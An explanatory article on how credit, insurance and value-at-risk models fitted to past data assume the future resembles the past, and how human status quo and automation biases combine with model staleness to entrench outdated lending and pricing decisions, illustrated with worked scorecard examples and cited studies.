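# How AI decision aids entrench status quo assumptions in finance and insurance

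## How lenders, insurers and risk managers use predictive models

AI decision aids in finance and insurance are computer models that estimate something uncertain, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or how much a driver will claim, and pass the estimate to a person or program that acts on it. Lenders have used them for decades. Developers build these models by fitting a formula to records of past cases, so their estimates rest on a status quo assumption, which is that the future will resemble the records. The people who use the models also have a status quo bias, meaning they tend to keep the current course more often than its merits justify. The assumption and the bias sometimes reinforce each other and cause entrenchment, in which a firm keeps lending, pricing or trading as before well after the conditions that justified it have gone.

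### One loan application

Suppose a woman asks a bank for £10,000, to repay in a year. The application form and a credit-reference agency supply a handful of facts about her, which modellers call features. In this invented case her debt payments take 35% of her income, she uses 60% of her credit-card limits, she has missed one payment in the last two years, and she has held her job for four years. A logistic scorecard, the oldest of the common credit models, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

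−5.6 + (2.0 × 0.35) + (1.0 × 0.60) + (0.8 × 1) − (0.1 × 4) = −3.9

The total is the logarithm of the odds that she will default. The formula 1 / (1 + e^3.9) converts it to a probability of about 2%. This is her probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a set period, commonly the next year. A statistical program finds the weights by trying many sets on records of old loans and keeping the set that makes the recorded defaults and repayments most likely.

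The bank uses the applicant's 2% probability of default (PD) to decide whether to lend to her and at what rate. It refuses anyone whose PD is above a cut-off, say 6%, so she qualifies. If a borrower defaults, the bank expects to lose 60% of the loan, so the expected loss on her loan is 0.02 × 0.60 × £10,000, or £120. That adds 1.2 percentage points to her interest rate. The bank adds another 4 points for its own borrowing costs, 2 for running costs and 1.8 for profit, and offers her the loan at 9%.

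Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* that banks also use probabilities of default (PDs) to calculate the capital they must hold, set provisions for bad loans and manage whole portfolios, so an error in a PD can affect all of these. Some PDs reflect a view of the future, which may be wrong, as well as past records. In *Headwind or tailwind?*, Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026) studied the PDs that banks in four large euro-area economies assigned to private firms. As public attention to AI rose after the release of ChatGPT, the banks lowered assessed default risk for borrowers in highly AI-exposed industries by about 5%. Such judgments are much easier to make about companies, which analysts may know well, than about a hundred thousand credit card applicants.

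### An insurance price and a daily risk figure

A motor insurer faces a similar problem, except that it sells the product before it knows the cost. Actuaries usually split that cost into how often a customer will claim and how large the average claim will be, and fit a regression model to each. Both models are closely related to the logistic scorecard and use features such as the driver's age, car and postcode. If they predict 0.08 claims a year and £4,000 a claim, the expected cost is £320 a year. The insurer then adds an allowance for the rise in repair bills since the data ended, plus its expenses and profit, which might bring the premium to £450.

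Banks and investment funds also want to know how much their shares, bonds and currencies could lose by tomorrow. The usual measure is value at risk (VaR), a loss that the portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 1%. The risk system calculates it each evening from current positions and price moves over a past period. A one-day VaR of £10 million at the 1% level means losses should exceed £10 million on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Managers give each trading desk a VaR limit, and a desk that reaches its limit has to sell or hedge.

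These models differ in how soon users can detect errors. A firm can compare a VaR figure with the next day's result, but it needs many months of daily results to judge a claim about one day in a hundred. A lender waits a year to learn the outcome of a loan prediction. Some injury claims take several years to settle, and the insurer keeps selling policies at the old price in the meantime.

### Training window, outcome period and validation

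A model's training window is the span of past data to which a firm fits it. The outcome period is the time the firm then waits to see what happened to each case, which is twelve months in the loan example. Together they mean that every model's data is already old at launch. Suppose the bank builds its scorecard in early 2026. It cannot use loans granted during 2025, because most of them have not had their twelve months. It fits the weights to loans granted from January 2021 to December 2023 and keeps the 2024 loans as a test. The model goes live in mid-2026 and stays in use for two years, by the end of which the newest loan used to fit its weights is four and a half years old. Some banks refit the weights with the test year included before launch, which makes the newest loan a year more recent. The records are also incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused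 would have repaid.

Validation checks that a model works on cases its developers did not use to build it, and the important part is testing it on later loans. Holding back a random tenth of the loans from 2021 to 2023 would show only that the formula had not memorised its data, because those loans came from the same economy as the rest. Academic comparisons often go little further than this. Baesens and colleagues used cross-validation, which fits a method to part of a dataset, tests it on the remainder and repeats with a different part. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it does not by itself test how a method would do on loans made years later. Even a test on a later year proves little if economic conditions were just as calm that year.

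Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, took 1.35 million loans made between 2007 and 2018 and scored each year's loans, from 2010 on, with models built only on earlier ones. They trained one model once, on all the loans from before 2010, and refitted another every year on the previous three years of loans. A window that short drops old conditions quickly, but it may contain no recession. The experiment's conditions were also more favorable than in real lending, because it treated each year's outcomes as known in time for the next year's loans. A bank with a twelve-month outcome period has to wait until the end of December to learn about the loans it made the previous December.

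### Ranking and calibration

A model can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well it ranks cases from low to high risk, and calibration is how closely its predicted rates match the rates that occur. The difference matters in later years of a model's use. To illustrate the difference, suppose a bank grants 4,000 loans, 1,000 in each of four risk bands, and waits a year.

| Band | Predicted PD | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
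|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 5 | 20 | 2% |
| B | 1% | 10 | 40 | 4% |
| C | 2% | 20 | 80 | 8% |
| D | 5% | 50 | 200 | 20% |

The predictions rank the bands correctly, from A as the safest to D as the riskiest, and the ratios between the predicted rates are exactly right. However, the actual rate in every band is four times the predicted rate.

The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly picked defaulter had a higher predicted probability of default (PD) than a randomly picked borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of individuals scores 1. The four bands score 0.73 because each contains some people who defaulted and many who did not. Multiplying every PD by four corrects them all but leaves the AUC at 0.73, because the AUC depends only on their order. The usual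 measure of calibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between predicted and actual rates. Here the correction reduces it from 6.4 percentage points to zero.

The bank's profits depend on calibration. The woman with the 2% PD is in band C. The bank charged her £120 for expected losses, but loans like hers lost £480 on average. The £360 shortfall was twice the planned profit of £180. The cut-off also failed. The bank meant to refuse anyone with a PD above 6%, but half of its 4,000 borrowers were in bands with default rates above that. The bank would have missed both problems if it had monitored only the AUC.

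When a model still ranks borrowers well but its PDs no longer match observed default rates, a bank can recalibrate it without changing its weights. Rahman and Tabassum do this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from old PDs to observed default rates. The curve never falls, so a borrower with a higher PD cannot drop below one with a lower PD. Retraining replaces the weights and may change the order of borrowers, and the bank has to validate the new model. Rahman and Tabassum assume, without measuring it, that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration, though people who have taken a model through a bank's approval committee would probably consider that figure low. The bank needs to observe loan outcomes before it can do either.

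### Regimes and drift

A regime is a period in which the relationships a model relies on, such as the one between a borrower's features and default, stay roughly stable. A regime shift is a lasting change in those relationships, as opposed to unusually bad results under the old ones.

Banks need both arithmetic and time to tell a bad year from a lasting shift in default risk. If a thousand borrowers each have a true probability of default of 2% a year, the bank should expect 20 defaults. Chance alone will produce 28 or more in about one year out of twenty, so 28 is no reason to doubt the model, but chance will almost never produce 80. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently. In practice they share employers, landlords and an economy, so defaults cluster, and bad years are worse than the calculation suggests even when the underlying risk has not changed. A single terrible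 year followed by a return to 20 defaults would not count as a shift, so often nobody can be sure until some time afterwards.

Two kinds of change can disrupt a model's results, and they call for different responses. Population drift is a change in who or what the model is applied to, while the relation between features and outcome stays the same. Suppose the bank launches a phone app and younger people with thin credit records start to apply. Band D grows from a quarter of new loans to 60%, while A and B shrink to 10% each. If the predicted PDs in the table had been right all along, the overall default rate would still climb from 2.1% to about 3.6%. Each band would default exactly as often as predicted, so the rise alone would not show that the model had failed or needed repair. It might need repair if the newcomers were unlike anyone in the training window, because the weights would then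 be based on very few comparable cases.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between features and outcome. Suppose rents and energy bills jump, and a household that spends 35% of its income on debt no longer has money left at the end of the month. People with the same features as before, who used to default at a rate of 2%, now default at 8%. Their application forms look no different, so the bank finds out when they stop paying. Concept drift may be temporary, for example if a government caps energy bills the following winter. If it lasts, it is called a regime shift.

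Real portfolios usually undergo both kinds of shift at once, since a recession changes who applies for credit as well as who repays it. Rahman and Tabassum do not assume which kind is occurring. They measure how far the mix of borrowers' features has moved from one year to the next, which a lender can see as soon as the applications are in. They also measure how well ranking and calibration have held up, which a lender can see only after the outcomes arrive.

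### The models in use today

Alternatives to the logistic scorecard have existed for some time. A decision tree sorts borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. Gradient boosting adds together hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones, so it picks up combinations that a scorecard misses, such as a high card balance that matters only for people in new jobs. Neural networks pass the features through layers of weighted sums and have far more weights to fit. According to Baesens and colleagues, gradient boosting has often been the strongest machine-learning method on tables of borrower data, while logistic models remain the reference for regulators and industry.

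Their own benchmark compared 33 methods on 14 default datasets. Newer methods called tabular foundation models had the best average results, particularly TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, and the gains were largest where data were scarce or defaults rare. Developers train such a model once, on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables, and then keep its parameters fixed. A bank gives it a table of past loans with their outcomes, along with the new applications, and gets PDs back without fitting anything. The bank still has to choose which past loans to include, which amounts to choosing a training window.

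Published estimates of how many firms use AI range from almost all to very few, depending on what counts as AI. *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), from the European Banking Authority (EBA), reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI, under a definition that covers a broad range of machine-based systems. The EBA's earlier *Special topic* on AI, based on spring 2024 data, listed plain regression analysis among the AI methods that most banks use, so even a thirty-year-old scorecard would count. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a global survey, found that 54% of respondents use AI for credit risk modelling and 58% for fraud detection, including pilots.

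In 2025 the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring. Those ten made up about 67% of all large banks that reported having it in live use, which implies a total of about 15 out of the roughly 110 that file such reports. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) write in *AI's impact on banking* that the workshop banks relied mainly on tree-based models for credit scoring and used neural networks mostly to detect fraud. None used generative AI to score borrowers. Many ran the new models alongside the old ones, at least for a while.

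Two details from these workshops matter for entrenchment. First, no bank allowed a model to keep learning after deployment, so that it would stay stable and auditable. The weights therefore reflect the training period until staff decide to refit them. Second, although the banks described people as central, some automated small retail loans, and in some cases human involvement was limited to explaining a decision to a customer who asked. The banks reported this information themselves, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample.

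Firms use language models in a different role, mostly to assist staff. The two main UK regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that the samples differ. Generative AI accounts for 56% of all the systems. The Bank of England's 2024 edition put foundation models, a closely related category, at 17% of uses. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% have AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks in several steps, and the same share use agents to support decisions. Only 2% have agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expect to let agents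 take actions such as approving customer outcomes within a year.

Firms increasingly buy these systems instead of building them. In the same survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that UK firms rated as most important to their business, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Among respondents, 77% claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had developed themselves, compared with 24% for those they had bought. A firm that buys a model may not know which years its training data came from.

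Insurers are at an earlier stage with generative AI. The European insurance regulator, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 65% already use generative AI and another 23% plan to within three years. Most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Nearly two-thirds of the uses are internal, such as extracting data from medical reports and assisting underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and on what terms. The survey covered only generative AI, so it leaves out the regression models that insurers use to set premiums from past claims.

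## How a model comes to assume that the past will continue

The 2% probability of default (PD) that the scorecard gave the £10,000 applicant comes from loans granted between 2021 and 2023. About 2% of borrowers with features like hers defaulted within a year, and the bank takes that as her own chance of defaulting in the year ahead. This step relies on the status quo assumption, which is that for every combination of features the model will score, the probability of default is the same in the period of use as it was in the training window. The bank makes this assumption by applying old weights to a new application, even if nobody there writes it down or believes it.

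How much has to stay the same depends on what the model is used for. A bank that only ranks applicants needs the order of risk to hold, while one that prices loans needs the default rates themselves to hold. To forecast total defaults, it also needs to know the mix of applicants. Theory usually starts from a stricter assumption. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) notes that most work on how models perform on new cases has studied training and test cases drawn from identical distributions. Under that assumption, neither the mix of cases nor the relation between features and outcomes changes.

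### Overfitting, inaccuracy and prudence

A model can do well both on the loans used to fit it and on other loans from the same years, yet still carry a status quo assumption that is about to fail. The first test reveals an inaccurate model, which perhaps lacks a useful feature such as income. The second reveals an overfitted model, which fits accidents in particular records. For example, a decision tree with thousands of branches might single out four florists from Leeds who all defaulted, and give the next florist from Leeds a terrible score. The usual cures for overfitting, such as smaller trees or more records from the same years, do not correct a status quo assumption.

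Prudence is a deliberate choice, as when a bank expects 2% of its borrowers to default but sets money aside for 3%. The bank has departed from its best estimate on purpose and knows by how much. Keeping an existing model can also be prudent, for instance when a risk committee decides that one bad quarter is too little evidence to justify a new one and sets a date to look again. In both cases, somebody has considered that conditions might change. But a committee that renews the same decision every year for six years may have stopped considering that possibility.

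### What a calm window leaves out

Suppose that 2% of a bank's borrowers default in a calm year and 8% in a bad one, and that each year has a one in ten chance of being bad, whatever happened the year before. The long-run default rate is

(0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 8%) = 2.6%

If each year independently has a 10% chance of being bad, a window of n years contains no bad years with probability 0.9ⁿ. A model fitted to a window with no bad years gives an average probability of default of 2%.

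| Training window | Chance of no bad year | Average PD if there is no bad year | Average PD if there is one bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 73% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 years | 59% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 10 years | 35% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 20 years | 12% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

Across thousands of windows, the bank's estimates would average 2.6%. But the bank has only one window, and an estimate from three years of data is either too optimistic or much too pessimistic. In practice, bad years also tend to cluster. If they come in spells that last two years on average and still make up a tenth of all years, a ten-year window contains no bad years 54% of the time.

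For the woman with the 2% PD, a model trained only on calm years does modest harm. Her long-run PD is 2.6%, so the bank should charge £156 for expected losses. It charges £120, which cuts its planned profit of £180 by £36. The model does more harm at the cut-off, where the bank means to refuse anyone with a PD above 6%. If a bad year multiplies everyone's risk by four, as in the earlier table, each borrower's long-run PD is 1.3 times the calm one. A borrower approved with a calm PD of 6% therefore has a PD of 7.8% in the long run and 24% in a bad year. Everyone with a calm PD between about 4.6% and 6% gets a loan that the bank's own rule would refuse if it used long-run PDs. Longer loans are more exposed, since a five-year loan has a 41% chance of running into at least one bad year.

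Training data from a calm period also distorts a model's weights. Suppose two people own £200,000 houses, one with a £190,000 mortgage and the other with a £120,000 mortgage, and both lose their jobs. If house prices have risen by 10%, either can sell for £220,000 and pay off the loan. If prices have fallen by 10%, a sale brings £180,000. That covers the smaller loan but leaves the other owner £10,000 short, and that owner may well default. So in data from a rising market, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house (the loan-to-value ratio) seems to have little effect on defaults, and a model fitted to that data gives it very little weight.

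In *Why Do Models that Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) measured how the link between loan-to-value ratio and default changed over time. Using data on millions of US mortgages, they fitted a separate logistic model to each year's new loans from 2004 to 2016. Among home-purchase loans made in 2007, just before prices collapsed, borrowing more than 99% of the home's value raised the chance of default within two years by about 18 percentage points, compared with borrowing 60% or less. Among 2016 loans, the difference was 0.9 points. They found the reason for the change in a long-running survey of American households. Among owners surveyed from 1999 to 2003, those with a loan-to-value ratio ten points higher were about one point more likely to owe more than the house was worth two years later. Among owners surveyed in 2009, they were more than five points more likely.

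### Short windows and long windows

A lender can average default rates over a longer window, which is more likely to include a crisis, but the average then adjusts more slowly to a permanent change. Suppose the normal default rate rises permanently from 2% to 4%. After a year, a ten-year average has reached only 2.2%, because nine of its ten years predate the change. A three-year average has reached 2.7% and will reach 4% two years later, but its window will probably contain no crisis.

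Statisticians have worked out the best compromise for simple cases. If conditions were stable for the last K periods and very different before, the right window is K. If they drift, by at most Δ each period, then a window of k periods has a chance error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k and an error from stale data that grows in proportion to kΔ. The total is smallest when the two are about equal, which gives

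k ≈ Δ^(−2/3), with an error of about Δ^(1/3)

Two results in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) imply that if conditions change eight times as fast, the best window of past data is a quarter as long, and the error is twice as large even with that window.

Nobody knows K or Δ, so researchers have designed rules that choose the window from the data. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) describes one in which the user fits one model to old and new data together and another to the new data alone, then compares them on the new data. If the pooled model is worse by more than chance would explain, the user drops the old data. Such a rule needs outcomes from the new period, which lenders receive late. It is also designed to fit present conditions. After several calm years, it would give a lender good reason to discard data from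 the last crisis, because a model that includes the crisis predicts the calm years badly.

Choosing a training window gets harder as models grow more complex. A scorecard with a dozen weights can be fitted to a few years of loans, while a method with thousands of parameters needs more records and may have to use older ones. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* and conclude that analysts should choose the window and the complexity together. On three decades of US industry portfolios, their method improved out-of-sample R², a measure of how much variation a forecast explains, by 14% over fixed windows and regime-switching models, with large gains in recessions. Stock returns are known at once, but a lender using the same method would be choosing on evidence at least a year old.

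A long window can be the better choice even after a shift. In *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026), an experiment on spotting unusual data points outside finance, the model with the longest window adapted more slowly than the one with the shortest but ended up more accurate. This works if the new regime lasts long enough to fill the window. A ten-year window of loans takes ten years to fill, and by then there may well have been another shift. A model trained on a mixture of regimes can also mispredict each of them. Kiefer and Mayock fitted a logistic model to every year except the one they wanted to predict, including later years whose data no lender could have had. It still predicted 55% too few defaults for 2007 and 111% too many for 2015.

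### What models do beyond their data

If the records contain no year in which prices fell, a more flexible model cannot learn the danger from them any more than a scorecard can. Its predictions for a year of falling prices depend on how its formula happens to behave outside the range of the data, which differs a lot between types of model.

Suppose the bank adds local unemployment as a feature, and unemployment rises to 10% after staying between 4% and 6% throughout the training window. A logistic scorecard extends the curve it fitted to the training data. If the weight is 0.3 per percentage point of unemployment, the woman's PD goes from 2% at 5% unemployment to about 8% at 10%. If the weight is 0.1, it goes to about 3%. The bank has little basis for choosing between these weights, because unemployment barely moved while the bank was collecting data.

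A decision tree sorts borrowers into groups and predicts one probability of default for each group. If its highest dividing line for unemployment is below 6%, it predicts the same probability at 10% unemployment as at 6%, other things being equal. Gradient-boosted trees have the same limitation because their output is a sum of trees. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) describes a way around this for forecasts over time, in which trees set the parameters of a separate forecasting formula that can go beyond the range of past values.

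*Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (Farrell, Liang and Misra, 2020) uses data from a South African lender that sent loan offers to 40,507 people at randomly chosen interest rates. The paper compares three models of how many people would apply at each rate: a random forest, which averages many trees, each fitted to a random part of the data; a neural network; and a two-parameter logistic curve. After some smoothing of the forest, all three gave reasonable curves within the range of rates offered. Beyond that range, the forest predicted that the same share of people would apply however high the rate went, so the most profitable rate was infinite. The network stayed close to the logistic curve inside the range but gave very different answers outside it. Only the logistic curve produced a sensible optimal rate, because its shape forces predicted demand to keep falling as the rate rises.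 That shape came from economic theory, and the data included no offers at those rates to test it.

Xu and colleagues found that the most common kind of simple neural network, built from units called ReLUs, starts predicting along a straight line almost as soon as a feature leaves its training range. These predictions are right only if the true relation is a straight line and the training data vary in every direction. When one feature had stayed constant in training, the networks extrapolated badly even when the true relation was a straight line. An interest rate that sat near zero for a decade would be such a feature.

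Larger networks may behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* and found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards the single answer that would have been best on average in training. There were exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network, and they did not test loan data. If a credit model did the same, it would give its most unusual applicants a predicted default rate close to the average in its training data, which would be low if that data came from a calm decade. The researchers suggest training the network so that its fallback answer is cautious, which for a lender might be "refer to an underwriter".

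All of this concerns applicants or conditions that look unusual. Under concept drift, as in the earlier example of rising rents, the applications look ordinary. A scorecard, a boosted tree and a neural network will all keep their estimates for the woman near 2% unless their features include something about rents.

### The Lucas critique

In the mortgage example, a change in house prices was enough to make the weights wrong, even if nobody behaved differently. A further problem arises when people change what they do. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued, in what is now called the Lucas critique, that statistical models of the economy were a poor guide to new policies because the relations in them came from decisions people had made under the old ones. The standard example is the link between high inflation and low unemployment in past data. When governments accepted more inflation to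 get more jobs, workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages, and the link weakened.

It applies to lending because features such as the size of a deposit are also borrowers' decisions. Kiefer and Mayock draw on earlier research to argue that buyers choose how much to borrow partly based on what they expect house prices to do. A buyer who is flexible about the size of house and expects prices to rise will tend to borrow more and buy a bigger one. A family that needs three bedrooms and fears a fall in prices will tend to put down a smaller deposit. So a loan for 95% of a house's price may come from an optimist or a pessimist, and the proportions change as expectations in the market change. Lenders change their behaviour too, for example by checking incomes less carefully when they plan to sell the loans on.

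More data of the same kind does not solve this. If a bank has a thousand loans from 2021 to 2023 and the true default rate is 2%, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points by chance. With 100,000 loans, the error falls to about 0.04. The bank then has a very precise default rate for 2021 to 2023, but that rate is no closer to the 8% it will see in a bad year. In the South African example, the forest would recommend an infinite interest rate whatever sample the lender drew, so the usual statistical measures would show no uncertainty in the recommendation. Data from other regimes can help, as can outside knowledge about how borrowers respond.

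Researchers dispute how often the Lucas critique matters in practice. Kiefer and Mayock acknowledge that tests of it on economic models have given it relatively little support, although some later work found that those tests were too weak to detect the effect in small samples. Kiefer and Mayock's own results fit the critique but also fit other explanations, because the link between deposits and later trouble would have shifted in 2007 even if every buyer had behaved exactly as before.

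### A model fitted to a crisis

The definition doesn't require a calm training window. If the invented bank fits its scorecard only to bad years, the woman gets a PD of 8% and the bank refuses her. Under the fourfold rule, it refuses everyone whose calm PD is above 1.5%, which covers bands C and D of the earlier table, or half its borrowers. Most of them would have been good customers in nine years out of ten.

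These pessimistic predictions may also persist longer than the optimistic ones of a model trained in a calm period. A bank that lends too freely discovers its mistake when the loans go bad and it loses money, but a bank that refuses too many people never learns whether they would have repaid. Its next training window then contains only the safest borrowers and little evidence that it was wrong about the others.

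In the mortgage data, 11.8% of the loans made for house purchase in 2007 defaulted within two years, the highest rate in the study. The logistic model fitted to those loans predicted too many defaults for every other year, by as much as 363% for loans made in 2015. A random forest fitted to the same 2007 loans predicted too few for 2015, 543 when there were 9,619. The two results are not directly comparable, because the forest also had the actual later path of house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment, and counted a loan as a default only if 70% of its trees voted that way. Prices were rising in 2015, so few loans may have reached that threshold. A model trained on a year with many defaults therefore does not always predict too many. It carries over relations between features and outcomes, and the effect on the total depends on the features it has and how it turns them into a forecast.

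### Whether any forecast can do without continuity

Credit models are not alone in assuming some continuity, since every forecast does. As Farrell and colleagues write, prediction outside the data "by definition is based on assumptions and not the data". Even the 2.6% figure assumes that one year in ten will continue to be bad, which is hard to establish. If the true rate were one in ten, thirty years of records would contain no more than one bad year about 18% of the time, and five or more about as often.

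A lender can choose which things to hold constant. It could assume that people with large loans will keep defaulting as often as they did in the training period. Or it could assume only that people who lose their income and owe more than their house is worth will keep defaulting, and then estimate how many such people there would be if prices fell by 10%. A new law or government support scheme might invalidate the second assumption, but it is more likely to hold when house prices fall. It also lets the lender make that estimate before a fall happens. A model with a single weight on the deposit, fitted to a rising market, has no way to use the estimate.

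Assuming that the past will continue is often reasonable, which is a large part of the difficulty. In the invented economy, a bank that forecasts 2% every year is exactly right nine times out of ten. A bank that forecasts 2.6% every year is 0.6 points too high in a calm year and 5.4 points too low in a bad one. A manager who compares the two forecasts at the end of each year will usually find the 2% forecast more accurate, and has a 35% chance of going ten years without seeing it do worse.

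## How models and human inertia reinforce each other

A manager who has seen the 2% forecast prove more accurate than the 2.6% one for several years may stop comparing them, and a colleague who prefers the higher figure now has to explain why the bank should adopt a forecast that has been less accurate. Meanwhile, the bank builds its pricing, sales targets and budget around 2%. The model's status quo assumption gives people a reason to carry on as before, which makes them less likely to discover that the assumption is wrong.

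### Entrenchment, bias and error

Entrenchment starts when a bank could know that its model's estimate is out of date but keeps using it. A model can also be wrong without entrenchment. If rents jump, the scorecard underestimates defaults, and the bank loses money until it has seen enough missed payments to refit the weights. Some of that loss is unavoidable because of label delay, the time between a decision and the outcome that shows whether the prediction was right.

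People also resist change when no model is involved. Samuelson and Zeckhauser named this tendency in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), for which they gave students questionnaires about imaginary choices. One question asked how to invest a large inheritance, with four options: shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a very risky one, Treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read a neutral version. Others read that the money was already in one of the four, and that the tax and commission on moving it would be insignificant. Students chose an investment more often when it was described as the existing holding than when the question was neutral, and less often when something else was the existing holding.

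The remark about tax and commission removes the obvious sensible reason for staying put. A bank may have good reason to keep an old scorecard, because replacing it takes months of validation and the new one may have undiscovered faults. So a bank that keeps its model through a bad year may be showing status quo bias, or it may have judged correctly that a change would cost more than it saved.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* with a simulated flight task. Some participants monitored the instruments unaided, while others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, its users missed events that the unaided group caught. When it recommended the wrong action, many followed it even though their training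 and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

Status quo bias and automation bias can conflict. If a new model recommended halving every credit limit, a manager with status quo bias would resist and one with automation bias would comply. But once the model has been in use for a few years, following it means carrying on as before, so the two biases reinforce each other.

### The output as the default

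Once a bank has approved a scorecard, it keeps using the scorecard's estimate until somebody makes a case against it. How much this matters depends on how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose a committee replaces the scorecard only when defaults reach a level that would occur in no more than one year in twenty if the estimate were correct. For the thousand borrowers with a predicted default rate of 2%, that level is 28 defaults, again assuming that defaults are independent. If the true rate has risen to 2.5%, the bank will see that many in only about 30% of years. In the other 70%, the committee keeps a scorecard that underestimates the default rate by a fifth.

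If the burden of proof were reversed, the committee would have to replace the scorecard unless the results would be surprising at a 2.5% default rate, which takes 16 defaults or fewer. A scorecard whose 2% prediction is exactly right would pass that test in only about one year out of five. With the same data and standard of proof, the original rule usually keeps a bad scorecard, while the reversed rule usually discards a good one. Most banks would find the reversed rule absurd, with some justification. But the original rule also does harm, and nobody has to take responsibility for it.

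Individual loan officers face a similar imbalance. An officer who accepts the score has little to explain if the loan fails. One who departs from it usually has to give reasons, and a later default will look like a personal mistake.

### Applicants who never produce an outcome

A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it approves. Suppose 10,000 people a year apply for the £10,000 loan. The scorecard correctly gives a PD of 2% to the 8,000 who have held their jobs for a long time. It gives 8% to the 2,000 who changed jobs recently, because new jobs often ended quickly during its old training window. The labour market has changed since that window, and their true PD is now 3%. The cut-off is 6%, so the lender refuses all 2,000.

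Each year the bank sees about 160 defaults among the 8,000 borrowers it accepted, just as predicted, and every check it can run on those loans comes out well. At the 9% interest rate from the earlier example, a borrower with a 3% PD would earn the bank £120 after expected losses. By turning down the job-changers, the bank therefore forgoes £240,000 a year in profit that never appears in its records. If it had made the opposite mistake and given the job-changers a 3% PD when the truth was 8%, it would have expected 60 defaults among them, seen about 160, and discovered the error within a year or so.

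Refitting the scorecard on recent loans does not help, because those loans include no job-changers. Lenders often fill the gap with reject inference: they estimate how refused applicants would have behaved and add the estimates to the training data. If the estimates come from the old scorecard, the lender copies the old assumption about job-changers into the new scorecard.

The bank could instead lend to a random 100 of the people it would have refused. If their PD really is 8%, the bank would lose an average of £180 per loan, or about £18,000 in total. One year of results would be fairly informative, because five or fewer defaults would occur about 92% of the time if the true rate were 3%, but only about 18% of the time if it were 8%. The loss is small compared with £240,000 a year, but the manager who proposes the trial has to ask for a budget to make loans that the bank's own model classes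 as bad.

### Adjustments that put off rethinking

Old assumptions can become entrenched even when people update a model. For example, a bank might have two equal groups of borrowers, one with low debts and a probability of default (PD) of 1%, the other with high debts and a PD of 4%. Its overall default rate is 2.5%. Energy bills then rise, and the high-debt group starts to default at 12% while the low-debt group stays at 1%, which raises the overall rate to 6.5%. The quickest fix is to multiply every PD by 2.6. Total predicted defaults then match total actual defaults, so the model passes the headline check.

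Within the portfolio, the low-debt group has a predicted PD of 2.6% against a true rate of 1%, and the high-debt group has a predicted PD of 10.4% against a true rate of 12%. The bank therefore overcharges its safest customers, and if half of them leave, the overall default rate rises to 8.3% against a prediction of 7.8%. Multiplying the predictions again, this time by only 1.07, closes the gap. The corrections get smaller each time, so the model seems to be stabilizing, although nobody has asked why debt now matters so much more than it did.

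A bank is most likely to keep making such repairs when no single person is responsible for the whole process. The modelling team is responsible for how well the weights fit the data, while the credit team applies the cut-off and may not know which years the data came from. Each team can reasonably assume the other would have noticed a change. Buying a model from a supplier makes this worse, because firms tend to know bought systems less well than their own.

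### Moody's and the mortgage market

*Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia* (Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser, 2023) is the most detailed account of models and human inertia reinforcing each other in one firm. It reconstructs how Moody's, one of the three large American credit rating agencies, rated mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, using testimony by 19 current and former employees and more than 600 pages of internal documents. The models were statistical and predate modern machine learning, but the case is useful because the firm kept changing them.

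In *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article for managers, the same researchers use the term algorithmic inertia for an organisation's failure to keep pace with change despite using models meant to track it. Their opening example is Zillow, an American property website that bought homes at prices set with its own valuation model and lost $881 million on the business in 2021. Zillow resold its homes within months, so it discovered the problem quickly and closed the business, whereas losses on a mortgage bond take years to appear.

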